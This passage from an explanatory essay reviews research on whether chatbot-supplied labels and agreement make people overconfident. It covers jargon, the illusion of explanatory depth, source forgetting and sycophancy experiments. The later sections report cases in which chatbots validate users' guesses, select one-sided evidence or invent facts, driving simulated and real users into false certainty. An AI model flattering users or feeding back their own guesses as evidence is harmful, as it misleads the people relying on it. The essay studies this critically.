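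In the original study, the brain sentence helped bad explanations in particular, as we would expect if it was filling a gap. But Väth and colleagues found no reliable sign that its effect depended on the quality of the explanation. Their sample may have been too small to detect such a difference, and ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations.

They also report a classroom exercise in which, over several years, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated explanations of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to +2. The brain sentence lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the bad one's (from −0.04 to 0.07). This is only one finding, and the results varied a lot from year to year, but it suggests that irrelevant technical detail can spoil a good explanation for readers who know some science.

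Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 60 experiments and found a mild effect overall. The effect was about 0.28 standard deviations when experimenters asked how satisfying, good or understandable the material was, but only 0.09 when they asked whether people agreed with it or found it convincing. The meta-analysts noticed this difference after seeing the data, so it needs a planned test. If that test confirms it, technical wording may do much more to make the employee feel that the meetings have been explained than to make them believe that colleagues have secret doubts.

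### Hard to read and still satisfying

Research on processing fluency, or how easy something feels to read or think about, seems to suggest the opposite. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019), Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues had 650 American adults read three short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. Some people read versions with ten jargon terms in each paragraph. According to Ohio State News' *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020), the jargon version said the surgical robots work through "motion scaling and tremor reduction", while the plain version said that programming makes the robot's movements more precise and less shaky.

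The jargon lowered ratings of reading ease from 5.27 to 4.57 on a seven-point scale. People who found the paragraphs harder to read were more inclined to argue with them, and those who argued more saw the technologies as riskier and supported them less. The researchers measured these reactions but did not vary them separately, so they could not be sure that one caused the next.

Hillary Shulman, a communication researcher at Ohio State, led a second paper on the same 650 people, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, whose results were nearly the opposite of hardening. Those who read the jargon reported less interest in science and felt they understood less. They also felt less qualified to discuss it, according to Ohio State News.

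These findings conflict less with the candy experiments than they appear to. The plain paragraphs about robots were already informative, so jargon had no obvious gap to fill. In the candy experiments, too, jargon lowered satisfaction when it replaced the plain words of a fuller explanation. Ten terms in three sentences is also much more jargon than one or two terms. The two groups of researchers mostly asked different questions as well, since a text can be hard to read and still seem to contain a good explanation. Shulman has since co-written a commentary on the candy experiments, Rogers and Shulman's *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading* (2025).

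Jargon can even make people more cautious. In Cruz and Lombrozo's first three experiments, it made participants more inclined to ask an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true. *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality*, an earlier conference abstract on the same experiments, reports that jargon also lowered people's confidence in their ability to judge the claim. So a person can be more satisfied with an explanation and less sure of their own judgment. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that this may be reasonable if readers treat a term as a placeholder for knowledge that someone else has. But the expert a chatbot user can most easily ask may be the chatbot that supplied the term.

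Some researchers have found an "easiness effect", in which simple texts leave people too confident that they can judge a subject for themselves. But *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, an online survey of 1,192 people, did not reproduce the harmful effects of avoiding jargon. Less jargon made a text's author seem more honest and well-meaning.

### Reading a term and using it

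A term that is hard to read at first can become easy to use. The astrophysicist and novelist Alan Lightman told Physics Today, in *Speak plainly to attract people to STEM, study suggests*, that a term can serve as shorthand once a writer has defined it. "Pluralistic ignorance" takes some effort to understand, but an employee who has learned it can use those two words instead of describing again how each colleague misjudges the others.

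The fluency experiments tested only how easy the text was to read. Participants did not have to use the terms afterwards, for example to describe a new case or make an argument. Half of the people who read the jargon could hold the mouse over an underlined term to see its definition, in exactly the words of the plain version. This made no difference to how easy they found the reading. Shulman's explanation is that difficult words make people feel they don't belong, and a definition comes too late to change that. Alternatively, many participants may never have opened the definitions.

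None of these studies tested whether defining a term makes it easier to think with, or whether that ease makes people more confident in what they think. Study 3B came closest, because some people reused the jargon in their own explanations and rated those explanations more highly. But nobody had defined the terms for them, and the researchers did not measure how easy the terms were to use.

Unlike a mouse-over box, a chatbot usually defines a term in the same sentence, in language close to the user's own. The definition may therefore make the jargon easier to understand without reducing its authority. The experiments support only parts of this hypothesis. "Depathapy" came with a description in ordinary words and still made the explanation more satisfying, so a definition doesn't necessarily cancel the effect of a name. As background, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added explanations written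 by language models to technical charts of how AI systems reach their decisions. Readers' sense of understanding rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26, with larger gains among people who had seen fewer such charts. However, these explanations may have been good, and the experiment did not compare technical terms with plain ones.

The gap account also gives a reason to doubt the hypothesis. If jargon persuades people partly because they can't tell what it means, a clear definition might let them see that it explains nothing. An employee who reads the chatbot's definition of consent drift may notice that it describes a gradual slide but doesn't explain why it happens.

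An experimenter could test this with four versions of the same chatbot reply: a plain description alone, and the same description with an undefined term, with the term and a plain definition, or with only the definition. If the hypothesis is right, readers should find the reply with both the term and the definition about as easy to read as the one with only the definition, but more satisfying. If the definition exposes the gap, readers should find those two replies equally satisfying, and the reply with the undefined term more satisfying than either.

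## Do people mistake borrowed words for their own understanding?

People tend to overrate how well they can explain things, especially when they hear that someone else has the explanation. A name from a chatbot could have a similar effect, since it suggests that an explanation exists. But experiments with chatbots have had mixed results. In the largest set, people who learned from a chatbot thought they had learned less than people who searched the web thought they had, and they do seem to have learned less. Few of these experiments tested names, so applying their results to "consent drift" is mostly inference.

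### Zippers and can openers

Anyone who zips up a coat every morning probably feels they know how a zipper works. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who later studied the Vawnsies with Alexander Noyes, found a way to test that feeling. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on who is most prone to this kind of overestimate, describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
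2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a can opener or a zipper.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, connecting the steps in a causal chain.
4. They tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of how things work lower after writing explanations than before. Rozenblit and Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's belief that they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The drop can be fairly small. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one and rated all six again. The paper's statistics imply that the average rating of the explained device fell by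 about 0.3 times the standard deviation of people's changes in rating.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), procedures (such as cooking pasta) or film plots. This is probably because facts and procedures are easier to check. Someone asked for the capital of Peru either comes up with a name or doesn't, and someone who has cooked pasta can run through the steps. With a zipper, people may look at the visible parts and forget the hidden ones, or confuse knowing what it does with knowing how it does it. Everyday English makes it easier to confuse function with mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want to know which button to press, not how the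 radio waves work.

Abstract thinking may also hide gaps in a person's knowledge. "Consent drift" could therefore encourage the illusion, both because it is abstract and because its definition describes what happens in the meetings but not how it happens. An employee who recognises the result may feel they know the mechanism.

### A zipper and some snow

The usual interpretation of the drop is that trying to explain something shows people the gaps in what they know about it. Meyers and colleagues found that the effect is less specific. People who had tried to explain how a zipper works also reported knowing less about how snow forms.

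Part of any such drop could come from answering twice. People often rate themselves higher the first time they are asked, and they may take the second request as a hint that their first answer was too high. In their second and third experiments, with 327 and 264 participants, Meyers and colleagues therefore included a group that explained nothing. Explaining one thing still lowered people's ratings of others. More people seem to have dropped out of one group than the other, which could have left the groups different, but the researchers point out that the effect was smaller in the third experiment, where the dropout was worse.

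So feeling less sure of a belief doesn't show that the person understood it poorly. An employee who fails to explain how a dishwasher works might come away less sure of understanding the meetings, even if they understand the meetings well. To find out whether "consent drift" explains anything, the employee has to examine the explanation they gave, not how sure they feel afterwards.

The same laboratory had earlier found that failing to explain something can make people more willing to listen to experts. After trying to explain how trade with China affects the American economy, people revised their opinions more when they heard what most economists thought than when they heard what most of the public thought. Trying to explain how a helicopter takes off had the same effect.

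### Explaining a policy

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, proposed that strong political opinions often rest on the same illusion. In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, including a national flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Each person then explained how two of the policies work and rated their understanding of those two again. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

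The researchers also asked for people's positions on each policy, from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour), and calculated how extreme these were:

extremity = |position − 4|

Extremity is the distance from the midpoint of the 7-point scale, so an answer of 1 or 7 scores 3 and an answer of 4 scores 0. Among the 87 people who gave their position both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. Some of them may have felt obliged to sound moderate after writing a bad explanation. For that reason, the other 111 people gave their position only after explaining, when they had no earlier answer to soften. Their average was 1.19.

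In the second experiment, some people explained how a policy works and others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Only explaining the policy made positions more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people can take their reasons from values, hearsay or general principles without knowing much about the policy. The employee could likewise list reasons for believing in consent drift, such as the sighs and the abandoned plan, and still not know what keeps anyone quiet.

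In the third experiment, 92 people received a 20-cent bonus, which they could keep, turn down or donate to a group campaigning on the policy. Among those with the strongest positions, people who had explained how the policy would work were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons.

Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, where the original had analysed 112, and repeated the third with 343. People again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but their positions were no more moderate. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in its atlas of replications, lists this failed replication and another by Walker and colleagues (2023), who also found no reduction in extremism. It is therefore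 reasonable to expect people who explain a policy to feel that they understand it less, but there is much less reason to expect them to change their position.

The employee might similarly admit, "I can't really say why people nod," and remain just as convinced that colleagues doubt the plan. This can be reasonable. People knew that willow bark relieved pain long before anyone knew how, and the sighs are evidence of colleagues' doubts even if the employee can't explain their silence.

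But the failed replications tested what happens when people lose a false sense of understanding, usually long after they have formed an opinion, so they don't show that the false sense is harmless. If the phrase "consent drift" made the employee more confident, discovering later that it explains nothing might not undo that.

Extremity is also different from confidence. Someone can mildly favour a flat tax and be completely sure that mild support is right. Fernbach and colleagues didn't ask people how certain they were until after they had explained a policy, and dropped the question from the second experiment. People who were less certain held more moderate positions, but without an earlier measurement, the researchers could not show that explaining had made anyone less certain.

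*Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* describes an experiment that did weaken people's beliefs. The participants leaned towards a conspiracy theory, rating their agreement between 6 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. Some reflected on their reasons for believing it and others on their reservations, while a third group discussed both with a chatbot instructed to question them. Belief fell in all three groups, with no reliable difference between them, so listing reasons seems to have weakened belief more here than in Fernbach's experiments. However, the researchers chose people who had given fairly high ratings, so some of the drop may have come from asking them a second time. Reflection also weakened ordinary beliefs, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, by about as much, so it may make people more cautious without making them better at telling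 which of their beliefs are true.

### "The scientists understand it"

Steven Sloman, who helped run Fernbach's experiments and the ones on label entrenchment, proposed with Nathaniel Rabb in 2016 that other people's knowledge can make us feel that we understand something ourselves. They called this the community-of-knowledge effect. *You Understand, So I Understand* (Jones, 2018), a master's thesis on how jurors judge evidence, describes their experiments. Participants read short news items about supposedly new discoveries, such as glowing rocks or triangular lightning. Some items said that the scientists understood the phenomenon and could explain it, and others said that they did not, but none gave the explanation.

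Participants thought they understood the phenomenon better when they read that the scientists understood it. This did not happen when they read that the information was classified. They seem to have counted the scientists' knowledge as partly their own only if they could get access to it.

Jones ran a related experiment and found the effect again. Participants who read that experts understood a finding were more inclined to think they understood it too, particularly if the source was low quality. This gives some support to the original result, though one thesis is a limited check. Jones also points out that Sloman and Rabb did not test whether the effect shrinks when people have to explain the phenomenon, as the illusion of explanatory depth does.

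In the experiments on label entrenchment, a community's use of a word made an explanation seem better, whereas in Sloman and Rabb's experiments, a community's knowledge made readers think that they themselves understood. The phrase "psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance" might have both effects, because the employee learns that psychologists use the term and may infer that they can explain the pattern. The employee could look up the explanation, but may feel that they understand the pattern before doing so. The term "consent drift" might give the employee the same feeling, even though there would be no explanation to look up.

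People also rely on others for the meanings of ordinary words. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in 1975 that he could not tell an elm from a beech, although he used both words correctly and knew that they referred to different trees. He relied on people who know trees to tell them apart. *Overestimation of knowledge about word meanings* reports four experiments suggesting that children and adults overestimate their knowledge of word meanings because they underestimate how much they depend on outside sources to determine exactly what a word refers to. The effect was stronger in young children.

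This kind of dependence works well for "elm" because experts exist and agree on what it means. But if the employee uses "consent drift" with the same trust, the only source for its meaning is one chatbot reply, and a new chat may define it differently.

### Searching, and words that don't exist

Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil (2015) had some people search online for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zipper works, and then asked them how well they could explain unrelated topics without help. The searchers rated themselves more highly than people who had not searched. The topics were unrelated, so they could not simply have been reporting what they had just read. Eliseev and Marsh (2023) again found that searching raised people's confidence in their ability to explain things.

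*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, extends the point to AI. It suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or a chatbot, and that trusting the source makes this worse if its explanation is shallow but seems deep. This is plausible, but the essay offers it only as a possibility. The effect may also differ between search engines and chatbots, because a searcher has to choose between pages and may take credit for finding the answer.

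Some people even claim to know terms that nobody has defined. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning (2015) showed people lists that mixed real terms with invented ones, such as "annualized credit" in a list about personal finance. People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to say they knew the invented terms, even after allowing for how much they really knew. Warning people that some of the terms were fictitious did not remove this link. In another experiment, the researchers led some people to think they knew more about geography, and these people then claimed to be familiar with more places that do not exist.

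Atir and colleagues' finance experiments showed only that overclaiming goes along with feeling expert. Their geography experiment is better evidence that feeling expert causes overclaiming, because the researchers changed how much expertise people felt they had. All of these results come from a single paper.

This suggests that an employee who has read several books on management might think they half remember the term "consent drift". The chatbot's definition would then seem to confirm what they already knew, even though they had never seen the term defined before. It also suggests that learning one real term could make people less careful about the next by making them feel more expert. Nobody in these experiments learned a term from a chatbot, so both suggestions still need testing.

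### Learning from a chatbot

Melumad and Yun's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people, comparing learning from a language model's summary with learning through an ordinary web search on practical topics such as planting a vegetable garden. People who used the model gained shallower knowledge, even when the core facts were the same. This is the best evidence on chatbots and learning, but it does not show an illusion of understanding.

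People who used ChatGPT felt they had learned less than those who used Google, as Çelebi (2025) reports in *Study shows AI summaries kill motivation to check sources*. In one experiment, 1,501 other people judged advice that participants had written, without knowing how the writers had learned about the topic. They found the advice from the chatbot group less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

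Melumad and Yun think the difference comes from the work of searching. A person who opens several pages has to find the useful parts and put them together, while a person who reads a summary gets them already combined. Fisher's findings raise the possibility that the searchers only felt better informed, but the independent judges preferred their advice, so some of the difference was probably real.

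The study compared two groups, though, and does not show how accurately either group judged its own knowledge. Chatbot users could have felt less informed than searchers and still have overestimated what they knew. The employee is also in a different situation from someone who asks about vegetables and knows they lack information. An employee who asks about their own meetings may feel that they already have the information and need only the word.

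In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, a study cited in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Fernandes and colleagues had participants use AI to solve logical reasoning problems. Participants did better with its help but overestimated how well they had done. They misjudged their performance, which is not quite the same as misjudging their understanding. A person can get an answer right with a chatbot's help and know that they could not have done it alone.

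Students don't always notice when using a language model hurts their performance. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes research in which students practised with unrestricted access to one and then took an exam without it. Their performance declined, but they didn't recognise it. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* cites a study of undergraduates in which using ChatGPT raised students' ratings of their own mental engagement but led to lower test scores than traditional study methods.

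People can learn from chatbots. *The calculator analogy* reviews four large meta-analyses from 2025, all of which found that using language models tends to go along with better achievement. But these meta-analyses mostly help answer whether students understand more, which is a separate question from whether students know how much they understand.

Research on explanatory videos is closer to the situation of reading a single neat AI reply. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, 2025) reports two experiments with physics students. In the first, with 244 students, those who watched a video and then did a task applying its content to a new situation had less of an illusion of understanding immediately afterwards than those who only watched, by about 0.69 standard deviations. Students who knew little about the topic beforehand were more prone to the illusion.

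Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer also cite earlier research in which videos presented common misconceptions as correct physics and viewers still felt they had understood a great deal. The viewers had understood the explanation, but they wrongly believed it was true. An employee could likewise understand the definition of consent drift and wrongly believe that it describes what happened in the meetings.

### Whose idea was it?

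People can mistake a word for their own understanding even more easily if they forget that it came from a chatbot. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) had participants work on ideas and elaborations of them, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, and later tested how well they could recognise this material and say where it came from.

People were good at recognising the ideas and elaborations but often forgot their source. The researchers estimated that people remembered the source of a recognised idea 39 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for an elaboration. When they forgot, they guessed "AI" 43 per cent of the time for ideas, leaning towards believing that AI had not been involved, and 60 per cent of the time for elaborations.

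These figures give a rough estimate of how often people took the AI's ideas for their own:

chance of claiming the AI's idea = chance of forgetting the source × chance of guessing "no AI"

For ideas this is 0.61 × 0.57, or about 35 per cent. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table, assuming that people remember the AI's contributions as well as their own.

| | Source remembered | AI's contribution credited to oneself | Own contribution credited to AI |
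|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| Elaborations | 62% | 15% | 23% |

So people made mistakes in both directions, but with ideas they were more likely to take credit than to give it away.

It's hard to say which row applies to "consent drift". The employee had the hunch and the chatbot supplied a name and a definition, so the name might count as an elaboration. But a two-word phrase is easy to repeat, and after using it in a few meetings the employee may well remember it as the idea itself. Even when a transcript exists, people can be unsure who came up with a name. Published accounts of the Brooks case, for example, differ on whether he or ChatGPT took the lead in naming his theory.

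Forgetting the source could also make the evidence look stronger. Suppose the employee comes to believe that they noticed consent drift themselves, then opens the old chat and finds the chatbot describing it. It will look as though two observers reached the same conclusion independently, even though the chatbot was only putting words to facts the employee had given it. *The AI Memory Gap* measured only what people remembered, so it is still a guess that they would count such agreement as extra evidence.

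### What keeps people quiet?

An employee who has learned the term "pluralistic ignorance" can try the task Rozenblit and Keil set their participants and explain the silence one step at a time. The explanation might be that each person doubts the plan but sees the others nodding, takes the nods for agreement, and expects to be alone in objecting. So each person nods too, and everyone else sees one more person in favour.

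This explanation describes how each step leads to the next, and evidence could show that it is false. If it is right, colleagues should overestimate how many of the others like the plan. If they instead nod because they fear the manager, they may know that everyone else has doubts.

The employee will have more trouble with "consent drift", because its definition gives no cause. The employee has to add one, such as a tight deadline or a manager who sulks, and that cause is then the whole explanation.

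People can give an explanation without understanding it, because they can borrow a whole paragraph as easily as a word. If the employee asked the chatbot how pluralistic ignorance works, it would probably produce the same chain, and the employee could repeat it to a colleague. Listeners may not be able to tell whether a speaker understands an explanation or is only repeating it. In Cruz and Lombrozo's Study 4, lay readers gave the highest ratings to explanations that reused the original jargon.

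Bluffing is harder when the chatbot has not already answered the question. One such question is what would happen if the manager asked everyone for signed comments before the next meeting. If people stay quiet because they misread one another's nods, many of the doubts should appear in the comments, since nobody has seen anyone nod yet. If they stay quiet because they are afraid of the manager, the comments will probably be as polite as the meetings, since people have to sign them.

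## Does talking to a chatbot make people surer of what they already thought?

Talking to a chatbot sometimes makes people surer of what they already thought. People who talk to a chatbot that agrees with them usually end up surer of their view than people who talk to one that argues with them. The difference is smaller, and may vanish, when the agreeable chatbot is compared with a neutral one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) even found that an ordinary, fairly sycophantic chatbot moved people away from what they were first inclined to choose. This research is closer to the employee's situation than the experiments on labels and jargon, because most of the participants talked to a chatbot. But none of the researchers varied whether the chatbot gave a person's idea a name, so applying their results to names is again an inference.

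### A guess that comes back as evidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out how agreement could make even a perfectly rational person overconfident. The learner in their mathematical model is not vain and does not look for flattering evidence. The learner makes only one mistake, which is to assume that the chatbot's examples come from the world when they really come from the learner's own guess. The exchange has four steps:

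1. The learner sees some data, d₀, and gives each possible explanation, h, a probability. The notation for this is p(h | d₀), the probability of h given the data.
2. The learner picks one explanation, h*, choosing likelier ones more often, and tells the chatbot.
3. The chatbot replies with an example, d₁, of what one would expect to see if h* were true.
4. The learner treats the example as new evidence and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for doing so.

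An impartial chatbot would ignore h* at the third step and take its example from the world, and after enough examples the learner would approach the truth. With the sycophantic chatbot, Batista and Griffiths get this result instead:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The E stands for an average over all the guesses learners might share and all the examples they might receive. The equation means that learners, on average, give each explanation the same probability after the exchange as before it, so as a group they have learned nothing.

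Individual learners do change their beliefs, though. Suppose a hundred employees in different firms each think it 50 per cent likely that most of their colleagues doubt the current plan. Fifty of them tell a chatbot that their colleagues doubt it, and fifty say that their colleagues like it. The chatbot answers each with one sign, which is either suspicious (nobody works on the plan) or reassuring (people discuss it happily over lunch). Suppose also that 80 per cent of signs are suspicious in offices where most people doubt the plan, and 40 per cent are in offices where most people like it. A suspicious sign should then raise an employee's estimate that most colleagues doubt the plan from 50 to 67 per cent, and a reassuring one should lower it to 25 per cent.

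But the chatbot takes its sign from what the employee said, so an employee who guessed "doubt" gets a suspicious sign 80 per cent of the time, whatever the office is like:

average belief after guessing "doubt" = 0.8 × 67% + 0.2 × 25% ≈ 58%

average belief after guessing "like" = 0.4 × 67% + 0.6 × 25% ≈ 42%

The average across all hundred is still 50 per cent, but each half has moved towards its own guess. If each person keeps repeating the same guess, about half will become almost certain that their colleagues doubt the plan, and the other half almost certain that their colleagues like it, even though the chatbot has no information about any of the offices.

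This is a nearly pure case of hardening. Batista and Griffiths don't discuss names, but a name could contribute to it. Once the chatbot has introduced "consent drift", the employee may ask what the typical signs are, and the chatbot will list things that would happen in an office that had it. If the employee takes the list as information about offices like theirs, they make the learner's mistake, because the list only spells out the definition. Checking their office for the signs would give them new information, because some might be missing.

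### The 2-4-6 game

Batista and Griffiths ran an experiment with 557 participants to test whether people make the learner's mistake. They adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule they follow. A natural guess is "even numbers that go up by two". In this version, the rule was only that all three numbers must be even.

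In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, typed their guess at the rule and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. Everyone began with 2-4-6, and a version of GPT-5.1 supplied the next two sequences. The researchers gave it different instructions for different groups.

| What the chatbot did | Share who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
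| Showed even numbers that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Showed even numbers that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Ran the game with no instructions about sequences (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Someone who has guessed "up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 has no reason to think again, while a sequence such as 18-4-10 would rule the guess out. The default chatbot had effects close to those of the chatbot instructed to confirm. People in the default group became 5.4 points surer, although about 94 per cent of them still had the wrong rule at the end.

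There is direct evidence that an ordinary chatbot can raise confidence without improving accuracy. The rise was small and varied a lot from person to person. Most of the difference between the default and random groups arose because the random group lost confidence, so the main harm in the default group may have been that people never came to doubt their guesses. Also, 16.1 per cent of the random group dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, and the people who left may have been the most confused.

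The game also made participants unusually dependent on the chatbot. In Wason's original task, people proposed their own sequences and learned whether these fit the rule. In this game, they could only guess and wait for the next example. The employee has more freedom because they can also talk to a colleague.

Participants stated the rule in their own words, and the researchers did not vary whether the chatbot named it. A fifth group talked to a chatbot with instructions to validate them enthusiastically but none about which sequences to show. In that group, 11.8 per cent found the rule, about twice the share in the default group. These results show no sign that praise made the rule harder to find, and the choice of examples seems to have mattered more.

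### A hundred rounds of agreement

Two new sequences amount to a very short conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer simulation to study longer ones. The researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Washington, wanted to know whether agreement alone could produce "delusional spiralling", in which people become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs over a long chat.

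Their simulated user is unsure which of two claims is true, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round, the user voices one of the claims, choosing it in proportion to how likely it seems. The chatbot has two relevant facts. When it behaves impartially, it reports one of them at random. When it behaves sycophantically, it reports whatever would most strengthen the claim the user has just voiced, making something up if necessary. The user assumes every report is honest and updates by Bayes' rule.

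Each fact is only weak evidence, 1.5 times as probable if one claim is true as if the other is. But weak evidence adds up:

odds of the false claim = starting odds × 1.5^(facts for it − facts against it)

A user who starts at even odds needs only twelve more facts for the false claim than against it to pass 99 per cent confidence, since that gives odds of about 130 to 1 (1.5¹²). Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim within 100 rounds.

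Such spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They became significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became convinced of the false claim and half of the true one, depending on which they had happened to voice first.

The researchers then tried restricting the chatbot to true facts and making the user aware that it might be sycophantic. Each remedy made spirals rarer, but even the two together did not eliminate them. A truthful chatbot can still tell a worried user about a child's severe allergic reaction and leave out the new study that found no link between vaccines and autism. Users who knew about sycophancy coped well when it was extreme, because it was obvious, but they were more vulnerable when it was moderate. They also did worse against selected facts than against invented ones, probably because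 selection is harder to notice.

That last result is relevant to the employee, because a reply about consent drift may contain nothing false. People do sometimes nod at plans they dislike, and groups do sometimes slide into decisions. Even after checking every sentence, the employee would have read only one side.

Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, which is too pessimistic in one respect. The simulated user's only source of information is the chatbot, while real people can ask a friend, stop listening, or consult a different chatbot, as Allan Brooks eventually did. The simulation shows that agreement is enough to cause a spiral under these conditions, but it can't be used to estimate how often real conversations go this way.

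### Surer than whom?

Experiments with real conversations have had mixed results, and much of the disagreement comes from what each team used for comparison. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their view on gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short discussion with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate some participants' views and to question others'. Another group used the chatbot with no special instructions, and a control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and used GPT-5.

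Talking to the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking to the questioning ones made them less so. Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased, so they were unlikely to discount the agreement they received. However, Conlon and Schwardmann, who discuss these experiments, note that the standard models had no effect on political attitudes. Researchers had told the validating chatbots to agree, so the rise in certainty may not extend to the chatbots most people use.

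Certainty of this kind could mean feeling clear about what you think or feeling that you are correct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how far people felt they were "in the right" in a conflict, which is closer to feeling correct. Its 2025 preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 people, and the version published in *Science* in March 2026 reported three with 2,405.

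In two of these, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the online forum "Am I the Asshole?", where readers had judged their side to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a live chatbot over eight turns. Those who got endorsement felt more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 per cent after an endorsing one.

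If one accepts the forum's verdict as a rough standard of accuracy for the imagined disputes, the endorsed participants became surer of something false. But everyone in these experiments received either endorsement or disapproval. Without a neutral group, the experiments can't show how much of the gap came from endorsement making people surer and how much from disapproval making them reconsider. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because people often read them as quiet approval.

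In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared sycophantic and challenging chatbots with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In their longest experiment, with 1,364 participants, people in the chatbot groups discussed personal matters such as relationships and careers every other day for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt surer of their perspective than those with the challenging one, but not reliably surer than those with the neutral one. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, rather than building up gradually as the mathematical models predict.

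However, the chatbots in this experiment had no memory of earlier sessions, which would prevent an idea from growing across sessions as it did in Brooks's single long conversation. And in a shorter experiment by the same team, in which 391 people had one conversation each, the sycophantic chatbot got higher ratings from its users than the neutral one did for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next. In a test with another 1,099 people, this time about interpersonal conflicts, the sycophantic chatbot did not lead people to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. This makes it more likely that disapproval accounts for part of what Cheng and colleagues found, although blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right.

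A newer, smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three public questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with a version of GPT-5.4. Confidence rose an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ reliably among a default chatbot, two sycophantic ones and an "objective" one that the researchers had told to put accuracy before agreement. But people lost confidence in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective chatbot and in only 3.6 per cent of those with the default one.

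Everyone in this experiment talked to a chatbot, so some of the average rise may have come just from putting an opinion into words several times, as in Petrocelli and colleagues' experiment. With about 50 people per group, Naveed and Fain could also have missed moderate differences between groups.

Disagreement generally seems to lower confidence more reliably than agreement raises it. An agreeable chatbot may harm someone with a hunch about meetings mainly by not asking questions, such as whether anyone has actually said they dislike the plan.

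### When a chatbot weakens a belief

Chatbots can also make people less sure of their beliefs, even ones they have held for years. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by giving counterarguments tailored to each person. In another experiment, with 955 people, a chatbot weakened both conspiracy beliefs and other fringe beliefs by arguing against them.

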